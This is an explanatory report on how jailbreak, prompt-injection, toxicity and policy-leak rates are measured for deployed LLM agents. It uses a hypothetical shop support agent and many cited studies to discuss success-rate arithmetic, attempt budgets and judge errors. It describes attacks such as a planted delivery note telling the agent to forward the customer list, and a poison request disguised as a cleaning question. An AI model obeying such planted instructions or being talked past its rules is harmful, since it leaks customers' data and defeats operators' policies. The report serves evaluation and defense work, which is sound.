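# Jailbreak rate, toxicity and policy leaks as metrics for deployed LLM agents

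## What do jailbreak rate, toxicity and policy leaks mean for a deployed agent?

Jailbreak rate, toxicity rate and policy-leak rate measure how often an AI agent fails in ways its operator has tried to prevent. Jailbreak rate covers cases where users get the agent to do what its safety rules forbid, toxicity rate covers abusive language in its output, and policy-leak rate covers confidential information it reveals. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and businesses that build on the model can compute their own. Nearly all of the figures are fractions, and much of the difficulty in interpreting them comes from not knowing what the numerator and denominator are.

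An agent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools such as e-mail, a browser or a database, which it uses to carry out tasks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a loop in which software acts on the model's output and feeds the result back to the model as new input. This loop changes what a test has to cover. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare testing a bare model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

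Suppose an online kitchenware shop runs an ordinary support agent. The agent reads customers' messages, order records and the returns policy, and sends e-mail in the shop's name. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, the shop tells the agent to offer vouchers only for late deliveries and to discuss an order only with the customer who placed it.

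### What can go wrong at the shop

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its safety rules forbid. For example, a customer has jailbroken a support agent if they disguise a request for help making a poison as a question about cleaning products and get a useful answer.

In a direct prompt injection, the user overrides the operator's instructions instead. For example, a customer whose parcel came on time might persuade the agent to issue a voucher meant for late deliveries. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injections from jailbreaks roughly by whether the result would be acceptable in another setting. A direct injection obtains something that would be (the paper's example is a pricing algorithm, which an internal auditor may see), while a jailbreak seeks something off limits in every setting, such as help with a bioweapon. An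 agent can therefore resist jailbreaks well and still be talked into giving vouchers to customers who don't qualify for them.

Not everyone separates the two this way. NIST classes both as "direct prompting attacks". When an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, the programmer Simon Willison called that a misclassification in his January 2024 blog post *Adversarial Machine Learning*. For measurement, using labels consistently matters more than which labels are chosen. If the shop starts counting voucher tricks as jailbreaks halfway through the year, its jailbreak rate will jump even though the agent has not changed.

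In indirect prompt injection, an attacker diverts the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in material the agent reads, without ever having to converse with it. For example, an attacker could place an order and write in the delivery notes that the agent should forward the customer list to an outside address. When an employee later makes a harmless request for a summary of new orders, the agent reads the planted instruction and may follow it. The attack can work because, as NIST explains, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

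Toxicity means abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning language, as defined by a stated scale or policy. For example, a customer writes for the third time about a cracked bowl, and the agent calls her an idiot.

A policy leak is the disclosure of information that is confidential under the operator's policy, such as hidden instructions, credentials or personal data. The support agent leaks if it tells one customer where another lives. Researchers also have narrower terms for some kinds of leak. For instance, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) uses "prompt leaking" for the extraction of hidden instructions. Some people use "policy leak" more broadly, for any forbidden output that gets past the filters. This report uses "policy violation" for that wider class and "leak" only for disclosures.

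Jailbreaks and injections are types of attack, while toxicity and leaks are types of output, so one event can count as both. If the planted delivery note works, the event is both an indirect injection and a policy leak, and adding the two rates would count it twice. A leak can also happen without an attacker, for example if the agent pastes the wrong address into a reply.

The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues is a useful guide to what evaluators measure, and it shows how much their practice varies. For toxicity, it lists the percentage of responses that contain toxic language, but also the average score from an automatic classifier, which is not a failure rate. For deliberate provocation, it lists the share of adversarial inputs that draw a forbidden response and, for agents, resistance to prompt injection. Tests of compliance and privacy are less standardized and depend on the business,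 and the survey suggests that a company may have to write its own test cases from its own policies. IntellAgent, one of the frameworks it describes, has tasks similar to those in the kitchenware shop, where the agent must check who a user is and refuse access to other users' information.

### Numerator, denominator and unit

The shop's operator could keep a ledger like this one, with two possible rates for each failure.

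| Failure | The shop counts one when | Rate in an attack test | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | the agent gives help that its safety rules forbid | goals achieved ÷ goals tried | conversations with a jailbreak ÷ all conversations |
| Direct injection | a customer obtains what the shop's instructions withhold | goals achieved ÷ goals tried | conversations with an override ÷ all conversations |
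| Indirect injection | the agent obeys an order note or an incoming e-mail | goals achieved ÷ goals tried | diverted tasks ÷ all tasks |
| Toxicity | an outgoing message meets the policy's definition of abuse | toxic replies ÷ replies to provocation | toxic messages ÷ all outgoing messages |
| Policy leak | a confidential item reaches someone with no right to it | items extracted ÷ items sought | tasks with a leak ÷ all tasks |

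The same agent can have very different rates depending on whether the unit is a message, conversation, task or attack goal. If 30 of 100,000 messages are toxic, the rate is 0.03% of messages. If the 100,000 messages came in conversations of ten, and no conversation had more than one toxic message, the rate is 0.3% of conversations.

Attack tests have the same problem in a worse form, because testers usually try more than once. An attack goal is one forbidden outcome that an attacker tries to obtain, in one or more attempts. Suppose the shop's testers write down 20 goals and try each ten times. Twelve of the 200 attempts succeed, and together they achieve six of the goals. The attack success rate, or ASR, is then 6% per attempt and 30% per goal. Both definitions are in use. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which reviews 76 papers on attack testing, defines ASR as a proportion of attempts.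 Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because the published figures reflect the fraction of goals achieved.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports both kinds of figure. On OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query, so 0.21% succeeded. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% when the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the attacks used in the two tests.

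The numerator also depends on which jailbreaks are counted. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by January 2026 a defence built by Anthropic had faced 198,000 attempts with no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. That count of zero leaves out the narrower jailbreaks that testers did find.

A percentage can also be based on very few cases. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, reports success rates of 100%, 75% and 75% against three models for attacks that aim to disrupt a service. This is one of the study's smallest categories, which hold two to four cases each, so one different outcome would change a rate by 25 to 50 percentage points. The paper notes this, but writing "three of four" instead of 75% would have made the small sample clear without a warning.

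### From finding failures to estimating rates

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to see how it fails. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, it traditionally produced qualitative findings about which weaknesses exist and which attacks expose them. One successful attack is enough for that. If a tester gets the support agent to send out a stranger's address once, the shop knows that it can happen and can fix the permissions, and knowing how many attempts were made would add little. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and don't object to it. They object to the later practice of turning the results into success rates and ranking systems by them.

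They explain the difficulty with a clinical trial. Say 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those numbers are beyond dispute for the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about patients who were never in it. The estimand is the exact quantity in the world that a measured rate should estimate, in this case survival among those other patients. The shop's 20 attack goals are like the trial patients, in that they matter for what they indicate about attacks outside the test.

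To say what the estimand is, the shop needs a threat model, a statement of what attackers want, what they can do and what counts as their success. In the version by Chouldechova and colleagues it has three parts: a criterion *s* that settles whether a response is truly a success for the attacker, a probability distribution over goals, and the conditions of attack, such as access and resources. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

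α = P( *s*(*R*, *G*) = 1 ),

where *G* is a random goal from the distribution and *R* is the agent's response to an attack that pursues it. What the testers compute is

ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*Rᵢ*, *Gᵢ*),

the average over the *n* goals on their list. Here *J* is the judge: the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two substitutions have taken place between the formulas. A list stands in for the distribution of goals, and the judge stands in for the true criterion.

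A jailbreak result can depend mostly on which harmful requests are tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A system card may therefore be accurate in describing a model as robust, even if users get toxic text from it the same week. The kitchenware shop should worry mostly about the ten-minute categories, and also about vouchers and addresses, which model developers are unlikely to test.

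Judges also make mistakes. When OpenAI investigated a low score for hateful content in its tests of GPT-5.5, it found that the cause was requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. A precise criterion can still fail to measure harm. Chouldechova and colleagues give the hypothetical example of one that counts a response as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

### Vulnerability and prevalence

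An attack test measures an agent's vulnerability, which is how often it fails when somebody attacks it. Even a careful test does not measure prevalence, the share of messages or tasks in real use that contain a given failure. The two rates can differ by a factor of thousands.

OpenAI publishes figures of both sorts for harassment. Its hard tests use conversations built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In the GPT-5.5 card, the models in the table gave disallowed responses to between 18% and 29% of the hard harassment prompts. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts harassment violations in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns, based on replayed real conversations. Even the lowest hard-test figure is about two thousand times larger. OpenAI expected GPT-5.6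 Sol to produce about as many violations overall as GPT-5.5, so the difference in prompts, rather than the change of model, explains a gap of that size.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked whether tests at OpenAI predicted if real-world rates of disallowed content would rise or fall from one model to the next. For kinds of content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, hard prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Replaying a uniform sample of real conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time.

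The arithmetic behind the gap is short. Let *q* be the share of the support agent's tasks that are attacks, *a* the failure rate on those attacks and *b* the failure rate on everything else. Then

prevalence = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

Two hypothetical versions of the agent fail in different ways. Version A falls for most attacks but almost never makes mistakes otherwise. Version B resists attacks well but often pastes the wrong customer's address into replies.

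| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed (*a*) | 60% | 5% |
| Failures per 100,000 ordinary tasks (*b*) | 2 | 200 |
| Prevalence per 100,000 tasks, if 10 are attacks | 8 | about 200 |
| Prevalence per 100,000 tasks, if 1,000 are attacks | about 602 | 248 |

Version A does far worse in the attack test, but when there are few attackers it causes only a small fraction of the harm that the other version does. Once attacks make up 1% of tasks, version A causes more harm. The shop does not control *q*, and *q* depends partly on *a*. If word gets round that the agent gives vouchers to anyone who asks in the right way, more people will ask.

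It is easy to leave out *q*. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts 1,315 confirmed harmful responses from Opus 4.8 under attack and reasons that, with millions of interactions a day, a success rate of this size means a steady stream of harmful output. The study's evidence supports its claim that "anyone willing to iterate" can get such output. But the amount depends on how many of those interactions are attacks, which attack tests can't measure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* was more careful with a similar figure. It reported that 3.77% of indirect injection attempts had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that this was not the probability of a breach in production.

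Watching only ordinary traffic is also a mistake, because it can miss rare but severe failures. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it keeps attack tests for failures that are rare and severe. In the shop's case, a delivery note that gets the agent to send out the entire customer list may never appear in a sample of ordinary orders, yet a single success would leak the whole list.

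## How is a jailbreak success rate calculated?

The kitchenware shop's test made ten attempts at each of 20 goals. Twelve of the 200 attempts succeeded, spread over six goals, so the success rate was 6% per attempt and 30% per goal. The shop could also report 0% by counting only goals where all ten attempts succeeded, because six goals sharing twelve successes means that none had more than seven.

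Each figure measures something different. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt at a given goal succeeds. *p* varies because some goals are easier than others. In the table, E[ ] means the average over the goals, and *K* is the attempt budget, the number of attempts per goal.

| Rate | What counts as a success | Expected value | The shop's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | one attempt that works | E[ *p* ] | 6% |
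| At least one of *K* | a goal achieved once or more | E[ 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ ] | 30% |
| All *K* | a goal achieved every time | E[ *p*ᴷ ] | 0% |

The single-attempt rate is appropriate for an attacker who has only one try, such as a fraudster who plants an instruction in one e-mail and never learns whether it worked. If the attacker can try again and one success is enough, as with a leak of the shop's customer list, the at-least-one rate is more useful.

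The all-*K* rate measures how dependable an attack is. Someone who posts a voucher trick on a forum wants it to work for every reader. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip maker Qualcomm, argue for this rate because a jailbreak prompt may work in only five of ten attempts even though the attack that produced it has a success rate of 80%. Their results also show why a report should state what it repeats. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rates did not fall when the judge's randomness was switched off, so the drop came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts and is little evidence about the attacks.

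### From one attempt to many

The at-least-one formula takes two steps. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, and in every other case at least one succeeds. For a goal with *p* = 0.01:

| Attempts (*K*) | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 1% |
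| 90 | 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ | about 60% |
| 392 | 1 − 0.99³⁹² | about 98% |

The agent is exactly as robust in the last row as in the first.

This calculation works for one goal, but it may not work for an agent's average rate, because two agents with the same average can behave very differently. For example, an agent has an average single-attempt rate of 10% if every goal succeeds on a tenth of attempts, but also if a tenth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do.

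| | *K* = 1 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds a tenth of the time: at least one success | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| Every goal succeeds a tenth of the time: all succeed | 10% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| A tenth of the goals always succeed: at least one success | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A tenth of the goals always succeed: all succeed | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The two agents also need different repairs. If a tenth of the goals always succeed, the operator can list and fix them, and limiting retries would achieve nothing. But limiting retries may be the best defence available if every goal succeeds now and then, because there is no short list to fix.

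Real agents fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance and attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rate is close to the prediction at ten attempts but far below it at 100, which suggests that a good share of the goals were very hard or impossible to achieve with these attacks. Putting an average *p* into the formula can only overstate the at-least-one rate, because the curve flattens as *p* rises. With enough attempts, the at-least-one rate approaches the share of goals that can succeed at all.

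Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results by attempt and by scenario, which shows how unevenly successes can be spread across scenarios. In tests of indirect prompt injection against agents that operate a computer, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, all in a single scenario. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, we would expect successes in about nine of them. Against Claude Mythos 5, a similar share of attempts succeeded (0.82%), but in four scenarios.

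The per-attempt and per-scenario rates can move in opposite directions. Across the 40 scenarios in the coding tests, adding a safeguard to Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be noise, but a developer who published only one rate could report either an improvement or a setback, depending on which one they chose.

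The measured success rate depends on how many attempts a test allows. In NIST's experiments on agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools. NIST concluded that several attempts may give more realistic results than one. Anthropic, however, calls the large number of attempts it allows deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and risk detection each time they try again.

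Both positions are reasonable, because the right attempt budget depends on how easily an attacker can retry. At the shop, a customer can open a new chat for free, so 50 or 100 attempts are plausible. An attacker who hides instructions in delivery notes has to place an order for each attempt. A single budget for the whole agent would be wrong for at least one of these attackers, so it is better to publish the rate at several values of *K*.

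Published injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 vary with the number of attempts, the safeguards and the environment. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent used a graphical interface without safeguards, and that the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The 200-attempt percentages for the graphical interface may rest on only 14 scenarios, since they match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios.

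All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula no longer applies. The at-least-one rate is still meaningful if testers measure it directly.

### When can two rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the estimands (the true quantities being measured) would support the claim if testers knew both perfectly. The second, measurement validity, requires each published rate to be a sound measurement of its estimand. In their clinical analogy, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one fails the first condition, no matter how many patients are studied.

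Their main example comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared their new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat with an older one, GCG. The new method succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request. It ran for 500 optimisation steps and then got one answer from the model. The new method left the request unchanged and varied the model's text-generation settings, collecting eight answers under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 answers to each request and passed it to the judge.

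So 89% is close to a best-of-392 rate, while 31% is a one-shot rate. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even comparison, in which the older method would also get 392 chances, using strings it had produced along the way, but they do not claim that the older method is better.

They then reran the experiment to measure the effect of the settings. The one-shot success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all of them, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from almost no chance of success to a small one. That barely changes the average but matters a great deal when each request gets 49 tries. Raising the temperature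 made the model less like the agent with a few reliable holes and more like the agent that fails occasionally on everything.

It is therefore unclear how much elaborate jailbreaks add to simply repeating the request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline in which the unmodified request got one try. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries too, at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

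The 83% is probably too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will, over 50 independent answers, wrongly count about 39.5% of goals as achieved. They also put 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at an ordinary temperature. With one answer each, none succeeded. With 100 answers each, 80% succeeded according to the classifier that Chouldechova and colleagues had used, 50% according to a language model with stricter instructions, and roughly 42% on an informal reading by hand. Even 42% is far above zero, so a jailbreak should still get credit only if it succeeds more often than the plain request does with the same number of answers.

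Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna, they compared DeepInception, which wraps a request in a fictional story, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request.

| | Original set-up | Success | Revised set-up | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | one answer | 32% | five answers | 66% |
| Rewriting | five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | one search of up to five rounds | 16% |

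Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. It had fewer starting points as well as fewer tries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of attempts from the effect of how they were arranged. The experiment also covers only 50 requests, with no repeat of the full run. It doesn't establish which attack is stronger, although either set-up alone would have appeared to.

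Attacks also have their own settings, and papers often report results only for the best ones. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) compares the success rate of the best single configuration with union coverage, its term for the share of goals that at least one configuration achieves. The paper tests nine configurations of PAIR, an attack in which one language model refines requests to another, and 36 configurations of an attack based on encoded text.

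| Attack and target | Average configuration | Best configuration | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Encoded text, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoded text, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Encoded text, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The gap between the best configuration and all configurations combined is 18 to 33 percentage points. Maple and colleagues therefore want papers to publish the whole distribution of success rates, including a measure of how unusual the best result is, calculated as the best rate minus the average, divided by the best. This measure is 0.80 for encoded text against Mistral-7B, so the average rate is only a fifth of the best.

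They interpret the gap as evidence that different configurations break different goals. They may be right, but some of the gap may come from more attempts, since combining 36 configurations gives the attacker 36 tries per goal and they did not run the best configuration 36 times for comparison. The distinction matters less to an operator than to a researcher, because a persistent attacker benefits from both varied configurations and repeated attempts. If an operator blocks only the best-known version of an attack, the other versions may still work.

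### Do the test goals break a rule?

The second condition, measurement validity, can fail even before a jailbreak is applied. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to be harmful, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. These figures could mean that the models were very unsafe, or that there was nothing wrong with answering the requests.

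When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests used by Chu and colleagues, they found many that a model could answer without clearly breaking any rule. The adult-content category included questions about how to use dating apps successfully and how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also compared all ten requests in the political activities category with OpenAI's policy at the time. Answering one of them, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly have broken the policy, and Llama 3 refused to answer it. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could help with something forbidden, so it could say yes without giving any help. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a failure of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow OpenAI's rules.

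The shop could make the same mistake. If a tester's goal is "get the agent to reveal a delivery address" and the tester asks for the address on their own order, the agent should comply. Before testing, someone should go through the list of goals and name the rule that each success would break.

Success rates for different categories of goals can be hard to compare, even when every goal is valid. Suppose jailbreaks of the shop's agent succeed for 40% of voucher goals and 10% of address goals. The agent's safeguards may be stronger for addresses, or the testers may have written harder address goals. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. They consider such a comparison meaningful if both sets of goals come from what users ask of the deployed system, because the difference then describes what happens in use.

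### What standard benchmarks settle

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are public benchmarks meant to give everyone the same test. HarmBench supplies a common set of requests and a common judge, and it fixes how long the models' answers may be. JailbreakBench also specifies what access the attacker has. If two developers run the same attack on the same requests with the same budget and judge, they are at least trying to measure the same thing, and readers know that neither picked easier requests.

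However, the problems with budgets and configurations also occur within standard benchmarks. Maple and colleagues took their requests and their judge from HarmBench and still found gaps of up to 33 points. Nguyen and colleagues found their reversal using a single list of requests and a single judge. A benchmark could make results comparable by prescribing a budget, but that budget might not suit a particular deployment.

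Using the same procedure does not guarantee an equally good measurement each time. If a developer trains a new model on text that includes the benchmark, the model's score may improve without the model becoming safer. The same judge may also make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Different procedures can also measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a system for Canada, where a test of toxic speech needs separate English and French versions based on a single definition.

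For the kitchenware shop, the largest gap is that no public benchmark contains its voucher rules. A standard score can help the shop choose a model but can't replace the shop's own tests.

### What a published rate must state

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check a result, down to failed calls and random seeds. Monteuuis and colleagues ask for less, chiefly the number of repetitions, the judge's temperature and a confidence interval. A reader who only wants to know what a percentage means needs at least the following:

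- what counts as success, and who or what judged it
- whether the percentage refers to attempts, to goals achieved at least once or to goals achieved every time, with the raw counts
- the attempt budget, the rule for stopping, and whether later attempts built on earlier ones
- how many attack configurations the testers tried, and whether the result is for the best, the average or all of them
- where the goals came from and which policy they would break
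- the version and settings of the agent, its safeguards, and what the attacker could see or change
- how often the plain request succeeded with the same budget
- how uncertain the result is.

Testers posing as customers pursued 20 goals, each of which would break a named rule in the shop's policy. They made ten attempts per goal, each in a new conversation with the shop's usual safeguards on, and two employees judged every reply. The testers achieved six of the 20 goals at least once (30%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52%), and 12 of the 200 attempts succeeded (6%).

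The interval uses Wilson's method, which Monteuuis and colleagues recommend because it works for rates near 0% or 100%. It is based on the 20 goals rather than the 200 attempts, since ten tries at the same goal reveal little about other goals. It also assumes that the 20 goals are a random sample of what attackers want, which is hard to defend when the testers wrote the list themselves.

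## How much does the judge distort the rate?

Two employees could judge all 200 replies in the shop's test, but not the 10,000 replies in a nightly test, so most large tests use software as the judge. The software's mistakes affect the success rate and can make an agent look several times more or less vulnerable than it is.

### The main kinds of judge

A keyword search is the cheapest judge. The tester lists phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and a program counts an attempt as successful if the reply contains none of them. Because the program doesn't check what else the reply says, it counts gibberish as a jailbreak and misses replies that apologise and then give the forbidden instructions.

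To build a trained classifier, developers collect replies that people have labelled as harmful or harmless and train a model to reproduce the labels. The classifier then scores new replies, typically from 0 to 1, and the tester counts every reply that scores above some threshold as a successful jailbreak. HarmBench's judge is a classifier like this, built on Llama 2 13B, and toxicity classifiers work the same way. Classifiers tend to misjudge replies unlike their training examples, and many jailbreaks produce unusual replies.

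The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with a scoring rubric. It receives the original request, the agent's reply and written instructions, then explains its reasoning and gives scores. A program turns the scores into a verdict. An operator can adapt this judge to a new policy by editing the rubric. However, the judge may refuse to handle harmful text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model to avoid such refusals in its comparison of six judges.

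Human reviewers read the request and the reply and apply a written policy. Usually several people label each reply, and the tester takes the majority or median label. Testers check software judges against these labels, although reviewers disagree and may not know whether, for example, a chemistry answer would work.

### What StrongREJECT rewards

Several later studies use a rubric that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It scores each reply as follows:

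score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

*Refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so any refusal gets a final score of zero. The other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. *Specific* measures how much detail the reply gives in answering the request, and *convincing* measures how credible the answer seems. A compliant reply with ratings of 4 and 2 scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A reply that agrees to help but contains nothing useful also scores zero. Because the formula averages the two ratings, an extremely specific reply can still score 0.5 even if it is nonsense.

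The last two terms matter because jailbreaks that get past a refusal often make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to refuse nothing. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also tried to reproduce an earlier study's 43% success rate in jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

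*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared nine software judges with five human labellers on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword search overstated success by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric and the HarmBench classifier each overstated it by 0.01. The keyword search's ranking of jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking. The human labels cost $2,500, or about $1.84 per reply. A small commercial model using the rubric could grade about 3,800 replies, from a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of StrongREJECT's requests, for less than a dollar.

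### When judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with a keyword search, a classifier and a language model following the StrongREJECT rubric. One attack translated each request into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English.

| Attack | Keyword search | Classifier | Rubric |
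|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (a fictional story) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

In the first row, the three judges counted 144, 94 and 4 successes in the same 150 cases. Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the lowest under the third.

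Much of this gap comes from replies that only translate the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies from the model Vicuna that had gone to the classifier and found that 31 were such translations. These replies contain no refusal, so they pass the keyword search. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 replies as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were translations that gave an attacker no help.

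The classifier clearly counted too many successes for this attack on Vicuna. But it found none for DeepInception, where the rubric found 37.3%, so it isn't always more lenient than the rubric. We would need human labels for the DeepInception stories to tell which judge was right about them. The judges may have used different definitions of success, since a keyword search checks only whether the agent refused. They also handled attacks that produced several replies differently. The keyword search needed only one reply without a refusal, a separate model chose the reply for the classifier, and the rubric judge kept the highest score. Even if two judges reported identical rates, they could have flagged different replies or made the same mistakes.

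### What accuracy can hide

Comparing a judge with human labels usually yields three figures. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real successes. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge flags.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.27% accuracy, 93.24% precision and 94.52% recall for its own judge. The judge splits a reply into pieces, extracts those relevant to the original question, refines the extract until it stops improving, and then decides whether what remains is a complete answer. The test set contained 330 replies from one model, none of them obvious refusals. Human labellers counted 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The judge caught 69 of these and wrongly flagged five of the other 257 replies.

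The paper tested other judges on the same set. The last column below shows the success rate each judge would have produced, calculated from the paper's published figures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% | about 8% |
| Refusal filter plus Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
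| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% | about 92% |

The judge based on Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged no replies, so it missed every successful attack. It was still right 77.9% of the time because that share of the attacks had failed. JailbreakRadar made the opposite mistake and counted almost any reply that showed willingness to comply as a successful attack.

The poor result for StrongREJECT seems to conflict with the close agreement that Souly and colleagues found. This may be partly because JailMeter labelled the replies by the same standard that its judge applies, a complete answer to the question, which puts judges with other definitions at a disadvantage. The sample is also small, and five errors in 257 are compatible with a false positive rate from 0.8% to 4.5%.

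### How errors change the rate

A judge can flag a reply for two reasons. Either the reply is a real failure by the agent and the judge catches it, or the reply is harmless and the judge is mistaken. Real failures make up a share of all replies equal to the true rate, and the judge catches a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of them. The remaining share, 1 − true rate, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction FPR (the false positive rate) of that. Adding the two gives

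expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two hypothetical systems that both fail half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but its mistakes differ between the two systems.

| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 46% |
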